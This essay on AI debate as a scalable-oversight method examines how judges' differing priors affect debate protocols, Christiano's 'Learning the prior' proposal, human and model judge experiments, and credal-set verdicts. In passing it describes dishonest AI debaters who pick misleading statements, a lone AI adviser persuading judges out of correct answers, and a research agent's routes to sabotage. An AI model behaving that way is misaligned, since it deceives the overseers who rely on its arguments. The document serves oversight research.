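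Arguments fare much worse when they need many judgments to all be right. Suppose Alice argues that an AI research agent is safe because each of 16 routes to sabotage is improbable. Reversing any one of those 16 judgments would change her conclusion, so the sensitivity is 16. With a limit of 4, she loses immediately, even if the judge would have agreed with her on every route.

She could try to get round the limit by pairing the judgments, then pairing the pairs, and so on through four levels. Each step then has a sensitivity of only 2 and passes. But if one judgment is false, a single run of the debate finds it with a probability of only 1/16, so the extra levels just replace the repetitions she avoided at one level. Li and colleagues defend the limit by saying that people should distrust arguments that need every one of many fuzzy judgments to be right. This seems a sensible precaution,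 although some true claims about safety may have no more robust argument to support them.

A prior supported by many considerations can pass if no small group of them is decisive. Alice might list 99 classes that contain the drug and say that the approval rate is below 20% in 66 of them. The judge could then check a few at random. But Li and colleagues assume that all parties accept the rule for combining sub-claims before the debate begins, and here the rule is to follow the majority of classes. Bob objects that the mechanism class should count for more than the other 98 together. A protocol that starts from an agreed rule cannot settle that objection. He would have to put it to the judge, and the dispute would again depend on a single decisive judgment.

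A low sensitivity does not show that the judge's answers are reliable either. If all 66 approval rates come from decades when regulators were stricter and the judge doesn't realise this, the judge will side with Alice on every random check.

### What the lower bound rules out

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Fix a tree of sub-claims with *d* levels in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every question at the bottom is different. Let an honest Bob and the judge work together, with the whole tree in view, and treat human judgment as a black box, meaning that they can learn about it only by putting questions to it. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, they need at least

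$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

questions. For 90% reliability with a ρ of 4 and three levels, this comes to 52. The proof shows that anyone who asks fewer questions must rarely look at some set of answers that would change the conclusion. If the oracle's answers in that set were different, the correct conclusion would be too, but the questioner would usually see nothing unusual.

The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, and Bob's are predictions of what people would say, so it does not mean that people must answer 52 questions. Doubly-efficient debate already needs very few human answers, but it requires much more work from the debaters. The theorem concerns one tree at a time, so it does not prevent Alice from finding a less sensitive argument for the same claim.

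The theorem also gives no reason to think that contested priors are especially hard. When everything depends on one prior, ρ is 1 and the bound is a single question. That question is easy to put to the judge, but the theorem does not cover whether the answer is trustworthy.

Finally, the bound might not hold for a protocol that used known structure in human judgment. In other areas of complexity theory, verifiers gain a great deal of power from access to the inner workings of a computation. Li and colleagues doubt that those methods would carry over, because they would require reading the "code" behind a person's judgments, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help. For example, if the judge's probabilities always obeyed the laws of probability, one answer would restrict others, and the proof could no longer change some answers while leaving the rest alone.

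### Learning the prior

The protocols so far take the judge's prior as they find it. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano tried to make human priors usable on problems too large for anyone to think through. The simple version, in which people forecast a sample of new cases and a network imitates them, works only if people can absorb the relevant past data. For larger datasets, Christiano proposed searching for a written document *Z* that contains the lessons of the data in a form people can use. It might include forecasting models, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The best *Z* is the one that maximises

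$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z)$$

Here *D* is the set of past cases *x* with known outcomes *y*. Prior(*Z*) is the probability people give the document *Z* before seeing the data, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is the probability they would give outcome *y* in case *x* if they took the document as true. Nobody could score millions of documents by hand, so models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment. People then use the winning document to predict new cases, and another model learns to imitate those predictions.

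Barnes explains the idea in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in the training photos are standing on snow, but some in the new photos are on grass. An ordinary neural network may learn to label as a husky any picture with a lot of white in the lower half. The labellers don't know the breeds either, but they know enough about dogs to find this rule absurd. They would give a much higher prior to the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf.

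In Barnes's example, the two rules fit the training photos equally well, so the prior determines which rule wins. The invented numbers below make the snow rule fit slightly better. People give the wolf rule a prior of one in a thousand and the snow rule one in a million. For each husky photo, they would give the correct label a 90% probability under the wolf rule and 95% under the snow rule. The scores are natural logarithms, so the rule whose score is closer to zero wins.

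| Rule | Log prior | Fit to 100 photos | Total | Fit to 200 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −6.9 | −10.5 | **−17.4** | −21.1 | −28.0 |
| White in the lower half | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 | −10.3 | **−24.1** |

The human prior keeps the sensible rule ahead with 100 photos but not with 200. The extra photos all show snow too, so they add to the snow rule's advantage without testing it on grass.

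The objective is Bayes' rule in log form, and Barnes shows that a suitable version of the method matches a correct Bayesian update on all the data. For the drug, one document might contain instructions to start from the mechanism class, and another to start from all candidates. Past approvals would count for or against each document. Where the records contain little evidence about mechanisms as new as this one, Prior(*Z*) determines the choice between documents, and it comes from the people whose judgments the model imitated. If those people disagree as Alice and Bob do, the method reproduces their disagreement or averages it.

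### Scoring a document too large to read

*Z* might have to be as long as a library to compete with a large neural network. Christiano suggested using debate to help people with both parts of the objective. This seems feasible for a prediction about one case, because the debaters can cite the few passages that matter. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that the prior is harder, because it concerns the whole document.

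In a discussion with Irving included in the 2022 post *Learning the smooth prior*, Rohin Shah sketched how such a debate might go. One debater gives *Z* a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other accepts the first figure but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹. They keep splitting the disputed half until they disagree about a single sentence. The debate has the same structure as the prime-counting one, except that it multiplies probabilities instead of adding counts.

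The difficulty comes at the end, when the judge must estimate the probability of the sentence given everything else in the document. Irving's example uses four sentences that describe huskies in nearly the same words, each with a probability of about 0.9. Because the sentences are nearly equivalent, the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9, whereas multiplying them as if they were independent would give 0.66. Adding the sentence that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.8, because it has little to do with huskies. A model that can generate endless variations on a sentence can produce huge groups of overlapping statements. A dishonest debater could select ones that look independent and so make a good document seem far too improbable.

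Irving hoped that one could work out the probability of the whole document from the probabilities of small groups of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this cannot be true in general. Compare these two sets of claims about a roll:

- It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 1 or 4.
- It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 2 or 3.

In both sets, each claim has probability 1/2, and each pair is true together with probability 1/4. But all three claims in the first set are true if the roll is 1, which has probability 1/4, while the three in the second set can never all be true. A judge who looked only at single claims and pairs could not tell the sets apart. Shah thought a debate about the last sentence would be like any other debate in which the parties can quote from a large document. Irving replied that neither of them could say what its transcript would look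 like, and took this as some evidence that a workable protocol might not exist.

A model that takes part in many debates could also give a high probability to whichever hypothesis is under discussion. Ten incompatible explanations might each receive 30% in separate debates, for a total of 300%, although each debate would look fine on its own. Evan Hubinger, who added comments to Irving's post, suggested letting a debater cite how the opposing model would have answered another question before it saw the current one. This would also help in ordinary disputes over priors. If Bob starts from the mechanism class only when that class favours his side, Alice could show the judge the drugs for which he started from a different class.

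Work on the proposal since then has mostly been discussion rather than experiment. Barnes called it a research proposal more than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a later interview in which Barnes said that no version yet seemed likely to work. About a year after proposing it, Christiano had moved away from using a huge text that another model summarises, and expected that *Z* would have to resemble the structure of the neural network itself. Irving also thought *Z* would probably end up being the network's weights. In that case, people would need to understand the network well enough to judge how plausible its contents are, which is a problem for interpretability research.

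*Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether it is time to give up and leaves the question open. Irving replied that people will need some simplifying assumption to understand a model's beliefs about probabilities, and that safety would then depend partly on how much the assumption leaves out. The July 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate still lists a Bayesian structure among the features its protocol lacks, and expresses hope that later work can add one.

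## Experiments with judges who start from different beliefs

Formal protocols take the judge's prior as given, so it matters how debate affects people who already have an opinion. We can't learn this from most experiments. Michael and colleagues, for example, used fiction so that their judges would have no opinion. Two later studies instead recruited judges on both sides of an issue.

### COVID-19 claims and two groups of judges

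For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 people and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones.

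Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then followed three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o, asking questions along the way, before answering again. For comparison, judges also heard from a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. The AI systems could cite articles, including misinformation, but the judges could not read the articles.

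Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with the single adviser. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with the adviser by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 among sceptics, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, but the adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate.

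A lone adviser arguing for the wrong answer often persuaded judges to give up the right one. Mainstream judges who had the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time, while sceptics kept it 60.9% of the time.

Two features of the study call for caution. Rahman and colleagues picked their debate judges from people who had already completed the adviser sessions, favouring those who had reasoned carefully, and careful people may gain more from any format. The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, 64.2% and 62.0%. Either their general beliefs mattered little for these claims, or they helped with some and hurt with others. So the study compares people with different outlooks, but it is less clear that their priors on the claims they judged were different.

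Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas copied from the human judges, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These model judges reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The higher accuracy does not show that simulated sceptics could stand in for real ones, because the personas did not make GPT-4o's verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating. The persona judges agreed with their human counterparts in only 66.1% of debates, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a persona (67.9%). Two judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% and unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time.

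Another test, on 184 climate claims, used only model judges. A correct adviser raised their accuracy and an incorrect one lowered it sharply, while debate gave steadier results. The test does not show how people with strong views on climate change would respond.

### Ten technologies and a false general belief

Carro and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. Each topic had a true and a false general statement, plus ten narrower questions whose answers people might guess from the general statement they believe. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that the US government merely funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, when it actually banned them.

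The study collected 507 human judgments, and about half the judges started from the false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. Each copy had to stay consistent with the general belief behind its answer, and neither had access to the judge's beliefs. Each person judged only one debate or heard from only one adviser, so nobody could apply lessons from an earlier session.

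| Judges' starting belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream (Rahman and colleagues) | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical (Rahman and colleagues) | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| True general belief (Carro and colleagues) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| False general belief (Carro and colleagues) | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

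Across both belief groups, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the adviser made no significant difference. Judges with a false general belief had the largest gain in the table, but most of them still ended up wrong. That group had only 45 people, and its gain is not significant by itself.

Of the 54 debate judges who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched away from it. Judges who start below 50% accuracy could improve just by guessing again, but they would then abandon right and wrong answers equally often, so guessing probably doesn't explain this improvement. Among judges who had the adviser, switches in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so accuracy barely changed, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

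Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. This part of the study bears most directly on priors, because learning one fact about American policy should help a judge only on that question, while giving up a false general belief should help on related questions too. These judges were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the new question afterwards.

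The 58.4% is not significantly different from guessing, and its confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%. Because it is very close to the 57.6% for judges who answered the debated question, Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit transfers. That seems too generous. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups spans about 28 points, so the data fit full transfer and no transfer about equally well. The test is a good idea, but it needs many more people.

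### Panels of judges

A developer might use several judges if single judges are unreliable. Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges after the fact into 72 panels of three people who had seen the same debate. Under majority voting, the panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

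If three judges are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For *p* = 0.6 this is 64.8%, and for *p* = 0.4 it is 35.2%. Voting amplifies whichever way the typical judge leans, so it can average out careless mistakes but cannot remove a prior that most of the panel shares. After a debate, the confidence-weighted panels were right 86.1% of the time when most members had started from the true general belief, and 44.4% when most had started from the false one.

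### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Results for AI judges were mixed. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues then told models to adopt either the true or the false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, but it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. This split could not occur among Bayesians who agree on the likelihoods, because the same evidence moves them all in the same direction. A simpler explanation than disagreement over the likelihoods is that the model was playing a part. Carro and colleagues instructed it both to answer authentically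 from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective for a good enough reason, and they acknowledge that these instructions may conflict.

Panels of models did not help much either. Increasing the panel from three members to seven brought no reliable gain. When all the members were copies of one model, those in a correct minority gave in during discussion more often than those in an incorrect minority (25.8% against 17.7% on panels of three). On panels that mixed models and personas, those in an incorrect minority gave in more often.

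Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. If so, an irreducible crux is close to the worst case for debate, because the debaters have no information left to give.

### When a critic has something to add

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more precise account of when debate helps. One model answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic that was free to agree or disagree commented on the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

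Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of debaters and judges. In three, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. In the other two, debate made no difference. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without working through it. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one such judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible, and before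 relying on a debate a developer can test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Neither condition is easy to apply to Alice and Bob. A better critic of a program is one whose verdicts more often match the test results, but there are no test results for a single disputed prior. Bob might have forecast many other drugs more accurately than the judge, but that returns the debate to which drugs count as similar. He might know more about the mechanism, but he has already shared everything he can put into words. Or he might be better at predicting what the judge will conclude, which is no reason to believe him. The judge can meet the second condition, but that does not help, since Alice's and Bob's figures are both correct.

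### Facts, priors and persuasion

Suppose a judge starts from Alice's 10% and so puts approval at 31% after the trial. After hearing Bob, the judge says 80%. Three quite different things could have happened:

- Bob produced a second trial with a Bayes factor of 9. Together with the first trial's 4, this takes a prior of 10% to 80%.
- Bob brought the judge round to his reference class. A prior of 50% and a Bayes factor of 4 also give 80%.
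- Bob simply argued well, and the judge has neither a new fact nor a new prior that supports the figure.

Comparing a judge's accuracy before and after a debate cannot show whether the judge learned a fact, changed reference class, or was only persuaded, but asking about another drug can help. Suppose this drug has the same mechanism and an equally good first trial, but no second trial. A judge who learned a fact should say 31%, and one who changed reference class should say 80%. A judge who was only persuaded has no reason to give either answer. Rerunning the debate with the same facts but different prose would help identify this last kind of judge, since the detective-story experiment found that presentation alone can change verdicts.

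The second and third cases can overlap, because rhetoric can also change a prior. When a crux is irreducible, a judge who switches has either reconsidered their assumptions or been swayed by rhetoric, and even the judge may find it hard to tell which.

The three studies mostly measure the first kind of change, with some of the third mixed in. In a debate about supersonic flight, one copy of Claude pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A judge who believes this learns a fact that refutes the false general belief, but has to take the debater's word for it. In a programming debate, the critic may supply an input that makes the program fail. The lone adviser's success in talking mainstream judges out of correct answers looks more like persuasion. Carro and colleagues' transfer test comes closest to measuring a changed prior, but its results were inconclusive.

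All three studies use questions with known answers, so none of them tests an irreducible crux. Researchers need known answers to count correct verdicts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which measured the debaters' own beliefs, used matters of opinion, so it could not measure whether its judge was right.

### An experiment with an irreducible crux

Researchers could get round this by inventing the drug and controlling the process that decides its fate. The experiment might run like this:

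1. Every judge and both debaters receive the same file. It gives the 10% and 50% approval rates and a trial result with a Bayes factor of 4. The debaters may not add facts.
2. The researchers privately tell half the judges to start from 10% and the other half to start from 50%. A computer decides each judge's outcomes using that judge's starting probability, and a proper scoring rule determines the judge's pay. The right answer is therefore exactly 31% for some judges and 80% for others.
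3. One debater argues for approval and the other against, without knowing where the judge started.
4. The judges give a probability before and after the debate. They then hear that someone else read the same debate and reached the opposite verdict, and they explain why in their own words.

The last step tests whether judges can identify the crux of the disagreement. Judges who understood the dispute will suggest that the other person started from a different approval rate, while those who missed it will suggest that the person misread the trial or fell for a trick. Some debates should have a different crux, such as the size of the Bayes factor. Otherwise, judges could score perfectly by always blaming the prior.

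Since the debate contains no new facts, ideal judges would not change their probabilities. Real judges make mistakes with Bayes' rule, so one who moves toward the right answer for their own prior may only be correcting their arithmetic. A judge who starts from 10% and moves from 31%, the right answer for that prior, to 60% has been persuaded. A control group should read the file without a debate, and another group should see a second trial with a Bayes factor of 9, which should move the judges to 80% or 97%, depending on their prior. If half the control group can name the crux, the researchers would need about 170 judges per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% among judges who see the debate.

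No AI debate study seems to have tested judges who start from different beliefs yet, but several studies from 2026 contain parts of such an experiment. The closest is *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026). Participants saw two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y filled with purple and orange balls in different proportions. A computer picked X or Y with a stated probability and picked a cart at random. Participants then saw one ball and estimated the chance that it came from an urn X. The two carts are like rival interpretations of the same evidence. Suppose X and Y are equally likely, and that purple balls make up 80% of X and 40% of Y in the first cart, and 30% of X and 60% of Y in the second. After seeing a purple ball, someone who weighs both carts correctly puts the chance of X at 52%. Someone who considers only the first cart, because it makes purple more likely, puts it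 at 67%.

Qiao classified more than 60% of participants as weighing both carts and about 17% as picking the one that fitted best. When X paid more, those who picked one cart raised their estimates for X by 8.4 points, while those who weighed both raised theirs by only 0.5. This suggests that judges who settle on a single reference class may be easier to sway than those who give each class some weight. But Qiao's participants all knew the same prior for each problem, and nobody argued with them. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) also gives people exact probabilities, and it presents the same problem either as a story or as coloured balls in urns. Comparing the two versions would be a good way to check whether an invented drug distracts judges from the numbers.

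Two other studies deal with naming cruxes. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had a model forecast each of 59 basketball games nine times from a fixed set of scouting reports. They also asked it to predict on which factual questions its forecasts would differ. After they grouped questions that meant the same thing, only 13.4% of groups contained both a predicted and an actual disagreement, compared with the 39.2% expected from shuffling the labels at random. The model was small, but the result is a good reason for researchers to build the crux into the experiment instead of asking the debaters what it is.

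Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, offer a way to score the cruxes that judges name. They value a question by how much its answer would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the main question:

$$H(p) - \mathbb{E}[H(p')]$$

Here *p* is the probability before the answer, *p′* is the probability after it, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Learning which reference class to use after the trial would be worth about 0.17 bits to someone who gave Alice's and Bob's equal weight before it. Confirming trial data that everyone already accepts would be worth nothing. Dai and colleagues estimate these values from price changes in prediction markets once a question has an answer. That method is impossible for an irreducible crux, but researchers who control the process can calculate the values directly.

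In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models isolate the crux of their disagreement for the judge, but the questions come from expert exams, and one of the models always starts with the correct answer.

The main weakness of the proposed experiment is that people probably give up a probability assigned a few minutes earlier more easily than a belief about vaccines they have held for years. So if judges kept to their assigned priors through a skilful debate, that would be good evidence that they also keep to their own, but if they abandoned the assigned priors, the result would be harder to interpret.

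## Verdicts that say how far they depend on the prior

A judge who cannot choose between Alice's 10% and Bob's 50% can still work out what follows from each. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. Berger describes it in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst takes every prior that seems reasonable, updates each by Bayes' rule and reports the spread of results.

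With the drug trial's Bayes factor of 4, priors from 10% to 50% give posteriors from 31% to 80%, which fall on both sides of one half. If a larger trial had given a Bayes factor of 20, the posteriors would run from 69% to 95%, and the judge could say that approval was more likely than not without deciding whether Alice or Bob was right.

The economist Edward Leamer argued for this kind of reporting in the early 1980s. The Center for Global Development's *Taking the Con Out of Econometrics* (2010) quotes his complaint that economists fit perhaps thousands of statistical models and report the one they like best. In a passage reproduced on Researchclopedia, Leamer proposes that they choose a range of assumptions and show the range of conclusions it produces. A conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is "wide enough to be credible" and the range of conclusions is "narrow enough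 to be useful". By this standard, the verdict on the drug is fragile with a Bayes factor of 4 and sturdy with one of 20.

*The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* argues that the sensitivity analysis Leamer proposed improved practice without revolutionising it, and that better research designs, such as natural experiments, improved it more. Likewise, a judge who can get better data should prefer them to a report on how much the existing data leave unsettled.

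It can be hard to tell in advance how much a prior will matter. Ruggieri (2018) gives Berger's example of an expert who thinks an unknown quantity is as likely to be above 0 as below it, with a 50% chance of being between −1 and 1. A normal curve fits this opinion, and so does a Cauchy curve, which gives extreme values more probability. If a measurement with a standard error of 1 then reads 1, the estimates are similar, 0.69 with the normal prior and 0.52 with the Cauchy. If it reads 10, they are 6.87 and 9.80, because the normal curve makes such a large value nearly impossible and pulls the estimate towards zero. Two debaters could accept everything this expert said and find out only after a surprising result that their priors differed.

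### Three forms of verdict

A debate could end with any of three outputs in place of a single answer.

| Output | For the drug | What the debaters would still contest | What the judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even prior | Approval is more likely than not if the prior is above 20% | The Bayes factor | Whether the prior is above 20% |
| Table of verdicts by prior | 10% gives 31%, 25% gives 57%, 50% gives 80% | The Bayes factor and which priors to list | Which row applies |
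| Credal set | Between 31% and 80% | The Bayes factor and which priors belong in the set | What to do when the priors disagree |

The break-even prior is the one at which a decision changes. If someone will act once the posterior exceeds *t*, and the Bayes factor is *K*, it is

$$p^{*} = \frac{t}{t + K(1-t)}$$

For "more likely than not", *t* is one half and the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + *K*), which is 20% when *K* is 4. With the same *K*, an investor who wants to be 80% sure would need a prior of at least 50%. The debaters can still argue about *K*. If Alice says it is 3 and Bob says 6, the break-even prior is 25% or 14%, and the judge can check the trial data to see who is closer. The judge then only has to decide whether the prior is above or below the break-even value, which is easier than choosing a number. For example, a judge torn between 30% and 40% does not need to choose, because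 both are above 25%.

Courts may already divide the work this way. Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, gives the impression that an expert witness in the United States can legally state only the strength of the evidence, for example as a Bayes factor, and not the probability that a defendant is guilty, so the court has to supply the prior probability of guilt.

A table suits a verdict that many people will use, since each can find the row that matches their own prior. But debaters can skew the table by choosing which priors to list. If Bob lists nine priors above 20% and one below, approval looks almost certain to anyone who counts rows. The judge could require a source for each prior, such as the approval rate for all candidates or for those with genetic support, and ignore the number of rows.

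### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that someone uses instead of a single distribution when the evidence does not single one out. It belongs to the theory of imprecise probabilities, which the statistician Peter Walley developed in an influential 1991 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of the set as a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the committee holds only the opinions that all its members share.

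The usual argument for credal sets compares two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody knows anything about the other. A person with a single prior may give heads 50% for both, although the first figure rests on far more evidence. A credal set can give exactly 50% for the first coin and a range for the second. Defenders of single priors reply that the difference in evidence affects how much new tosses would change the person's estimates, since one more head hardly changes an estimate based on a hundred tosses. This is true, but it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the first coin.

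For a debate, averaging is the more useful comparison. A judge who gives Alice's and Bob's priors equal weight ends at 63%, which neither debater defends and which hides their disagreement. Averaging can also create beliefs that neither of them holds. Suppose Alice gives each of two unrelated drugs a 10% chance of approval and Bob gives each 50%. Both treat the outcomes as independent, so Alice puts the chance of two approvals at 1% and Bob puts it at 25%. The averages are 30% for each drug and 13% for both, but if the approvals were independent, the chance of both would be 9%. A judge who adopts these averages therefore thinks that one approval makes the other more likely, which Alice and Bob both deny.

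### When learning widens the range

Credal sets have an odd property called dilation: learning something can make a range wider. Roger White's puzzle about dilation is easy to adapt to the drug. Suppose regulators have decided on the drug, and only a friend knows the result. The friend takes a fair coin, writes the true outcome on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the marks that show which side is heads. Before the toss, everyone gives heads a probability of 50%.

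The coin lands with "approved" facing up. It has landed heads only if regulators approved the drug, so the probability of heads now equals the probability of approval, which is 31% to 80%. If "not approved" had faced up, the range would have been 20% to 69%. Whichever side people see, the probability of heads goes from exactly 50% to a wide range.

White finds this irrational, because the visible word seems to be no evidence about heads, and because someone who knows they will soon have a wide range should arguably have it already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that every committee member is behaving sensibly. Members confident of approval should take the word "approved" as a sign of heads, and those confident of rejection should take it as a sign of tails. People with different priors would split the same way, and nobody would call them unreasonable.

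A judge can recognise dilation by checking whether the debaters agree about what the evidence favours. The word "approved" has a Bayes factor for heads of 0.44 for Alice and 4 for Bob, so she counts it against heads and he counts it in favour. The drug trial is not a case of dilation, because both debaters give its result the same factor. The good result widened the range, but a bad result would have narrowed it. With the likelihoods used earlier (good results for 60% of drugs that win approval and 15% of the others), a bad result has a factor of 0.47 and gives a range of 5% to 32%.

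The damage is greater when the set contains every prior that meets some loose condition. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, trace the problem to calculating the extreme posteriors after the data are in, because the exact data may have been very improbable under some of the permitted priors. Suppose the set allows any prior that differs from Alice's by shifting 1% of its probability elsewhere. The trial report lists whether each of 40 patients improved, and that exact list had a probability of about one in a trillion on any ordinary hypothesis. Someone can put the spare 1% on the hypothesis that the drug will fail and that the trial would produce precisely this list. That hypothesis then gets nearly all the probability, and an equally contrived hypothesis can favour approval just as strongly. To prevent this, the judge can have the debaters name specific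 priors before they see the data.

### Ranges too wide to learn from

If the set includes every prior from 0% to 100%, no trial can change it. Whatever the Bayes factor, priors of 0% and 100% stay the same, and each posterior in between comes from some prior. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

Walley accepted the result as the natural consequence of claiming to know nothing, and noted that sets of priors that fall slightly short of total ignorance can still lead to reasonable conclusions. For instance, in the drug example, a Bayes factor of 4 turns priors from 1% to 99% into posteriors from 4% to 99.8%, which is little help, but a factor of 1,000 raises the bottom of the range to 91%. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the completely open set is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would discard priors that made the evidence extremely improbable, but nobody has yet worked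 out exactly how.

For a debate, Walley's answer seems good enough, provided that neither debater can add a prior of 0% or 100% to the set without proof. The lowest prior in the set determines how much evidence is needed for every prior to lead to a yes. If that prior is 1%, the Bayes factor must exceed 99.

### Acting on a range

People often have to act even when the committee disagrees. Suppose a company must decide what to do with the drug, whose probability of approval is between 31% and 80%. The invented payoffs below are in millions of dollars.

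| Option | If approved | If not | Expected payoff at 31% | Expected payoff at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund it alone | +100 | −60 | −11 | 68 |
| Share the cost with a partner | +40 | −20 | −2 | 28 |
| Sell the rights | +10 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shelve it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, compare three rules for such choices:

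- **Maximin** picks the option whose worst expected payoff is highest. The company sells the rights, which bring in 10 whatever happens.
- **Maximality** rejects an option only if some single alternative is better under every prior in the set. Selling always beats shelving, so shelving goes, but the other three remain.
- **E-admissibility** keeps an option only if it is best under at least one prior in the set. Funding alone is best when approval is more than about 44% likely, and selling is best below that. Sharing the cost is never best, so it goes too.

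With a Bayes factor of 20, all three rules lead the company to fund the drug alone. With a factor of 4, maximin gives an answer but ignores how much the company might gain. Anyone who can add a pessimistic prior can also strongly influence maximin's result. Even with the factor of 20, adding a prior of 2% would lead the company to sell the rights under maximin. Maximality and E-admissibility are harder to steer toward a particular choice, but they leave the company with more than one option.

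Critics regard this indecision as a defect. Defenders reply that being undecided is a real state of mind, different from thinking two options equally good. If the company thought funding and selling equally good, an extra million for the rights would persuade it to sell. But the expected payoff of funding ranges from −11 to 68, so the company would still be undecided after the higher offer.

Adam Elga raised a harder problem about sequences of choices. Someone who knows nothing about a coin is offered two bets in turn. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Each bet could look bad to some committee member, so the person may refuse both, although taking both guarantees $5. Elga concluded that there is no good decision rule for credal sets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replied that Elga had not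 established this, and Elga later conceded that at least one such rule forbids refusing both bets. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both.

Elga's example still matters to a developer who uses thousands of verdicts, because cautious decisions made one at a time can add up to a needless loss. It makes sense to consider related decisions together where possible. For a single decision, the break-even prior is often the most practical guide. Funding the drug alone beats selling the rights if the prior is above 16%, so the company can concentrate on whether the prior exceeds that figure.

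### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

Training debaters to report ranges requires a reward that is highest when the range is honest. The Brier score does this for a single probability. The most obvious extension to ranges, scoring whichever end turns out better, fails because it rewards the widest range. A debater who reports 31% to 80% is scored on 80% if regulators approve the drug and on 31% if they do not, so one who reports 0% to 100% gets a perfect score every time.

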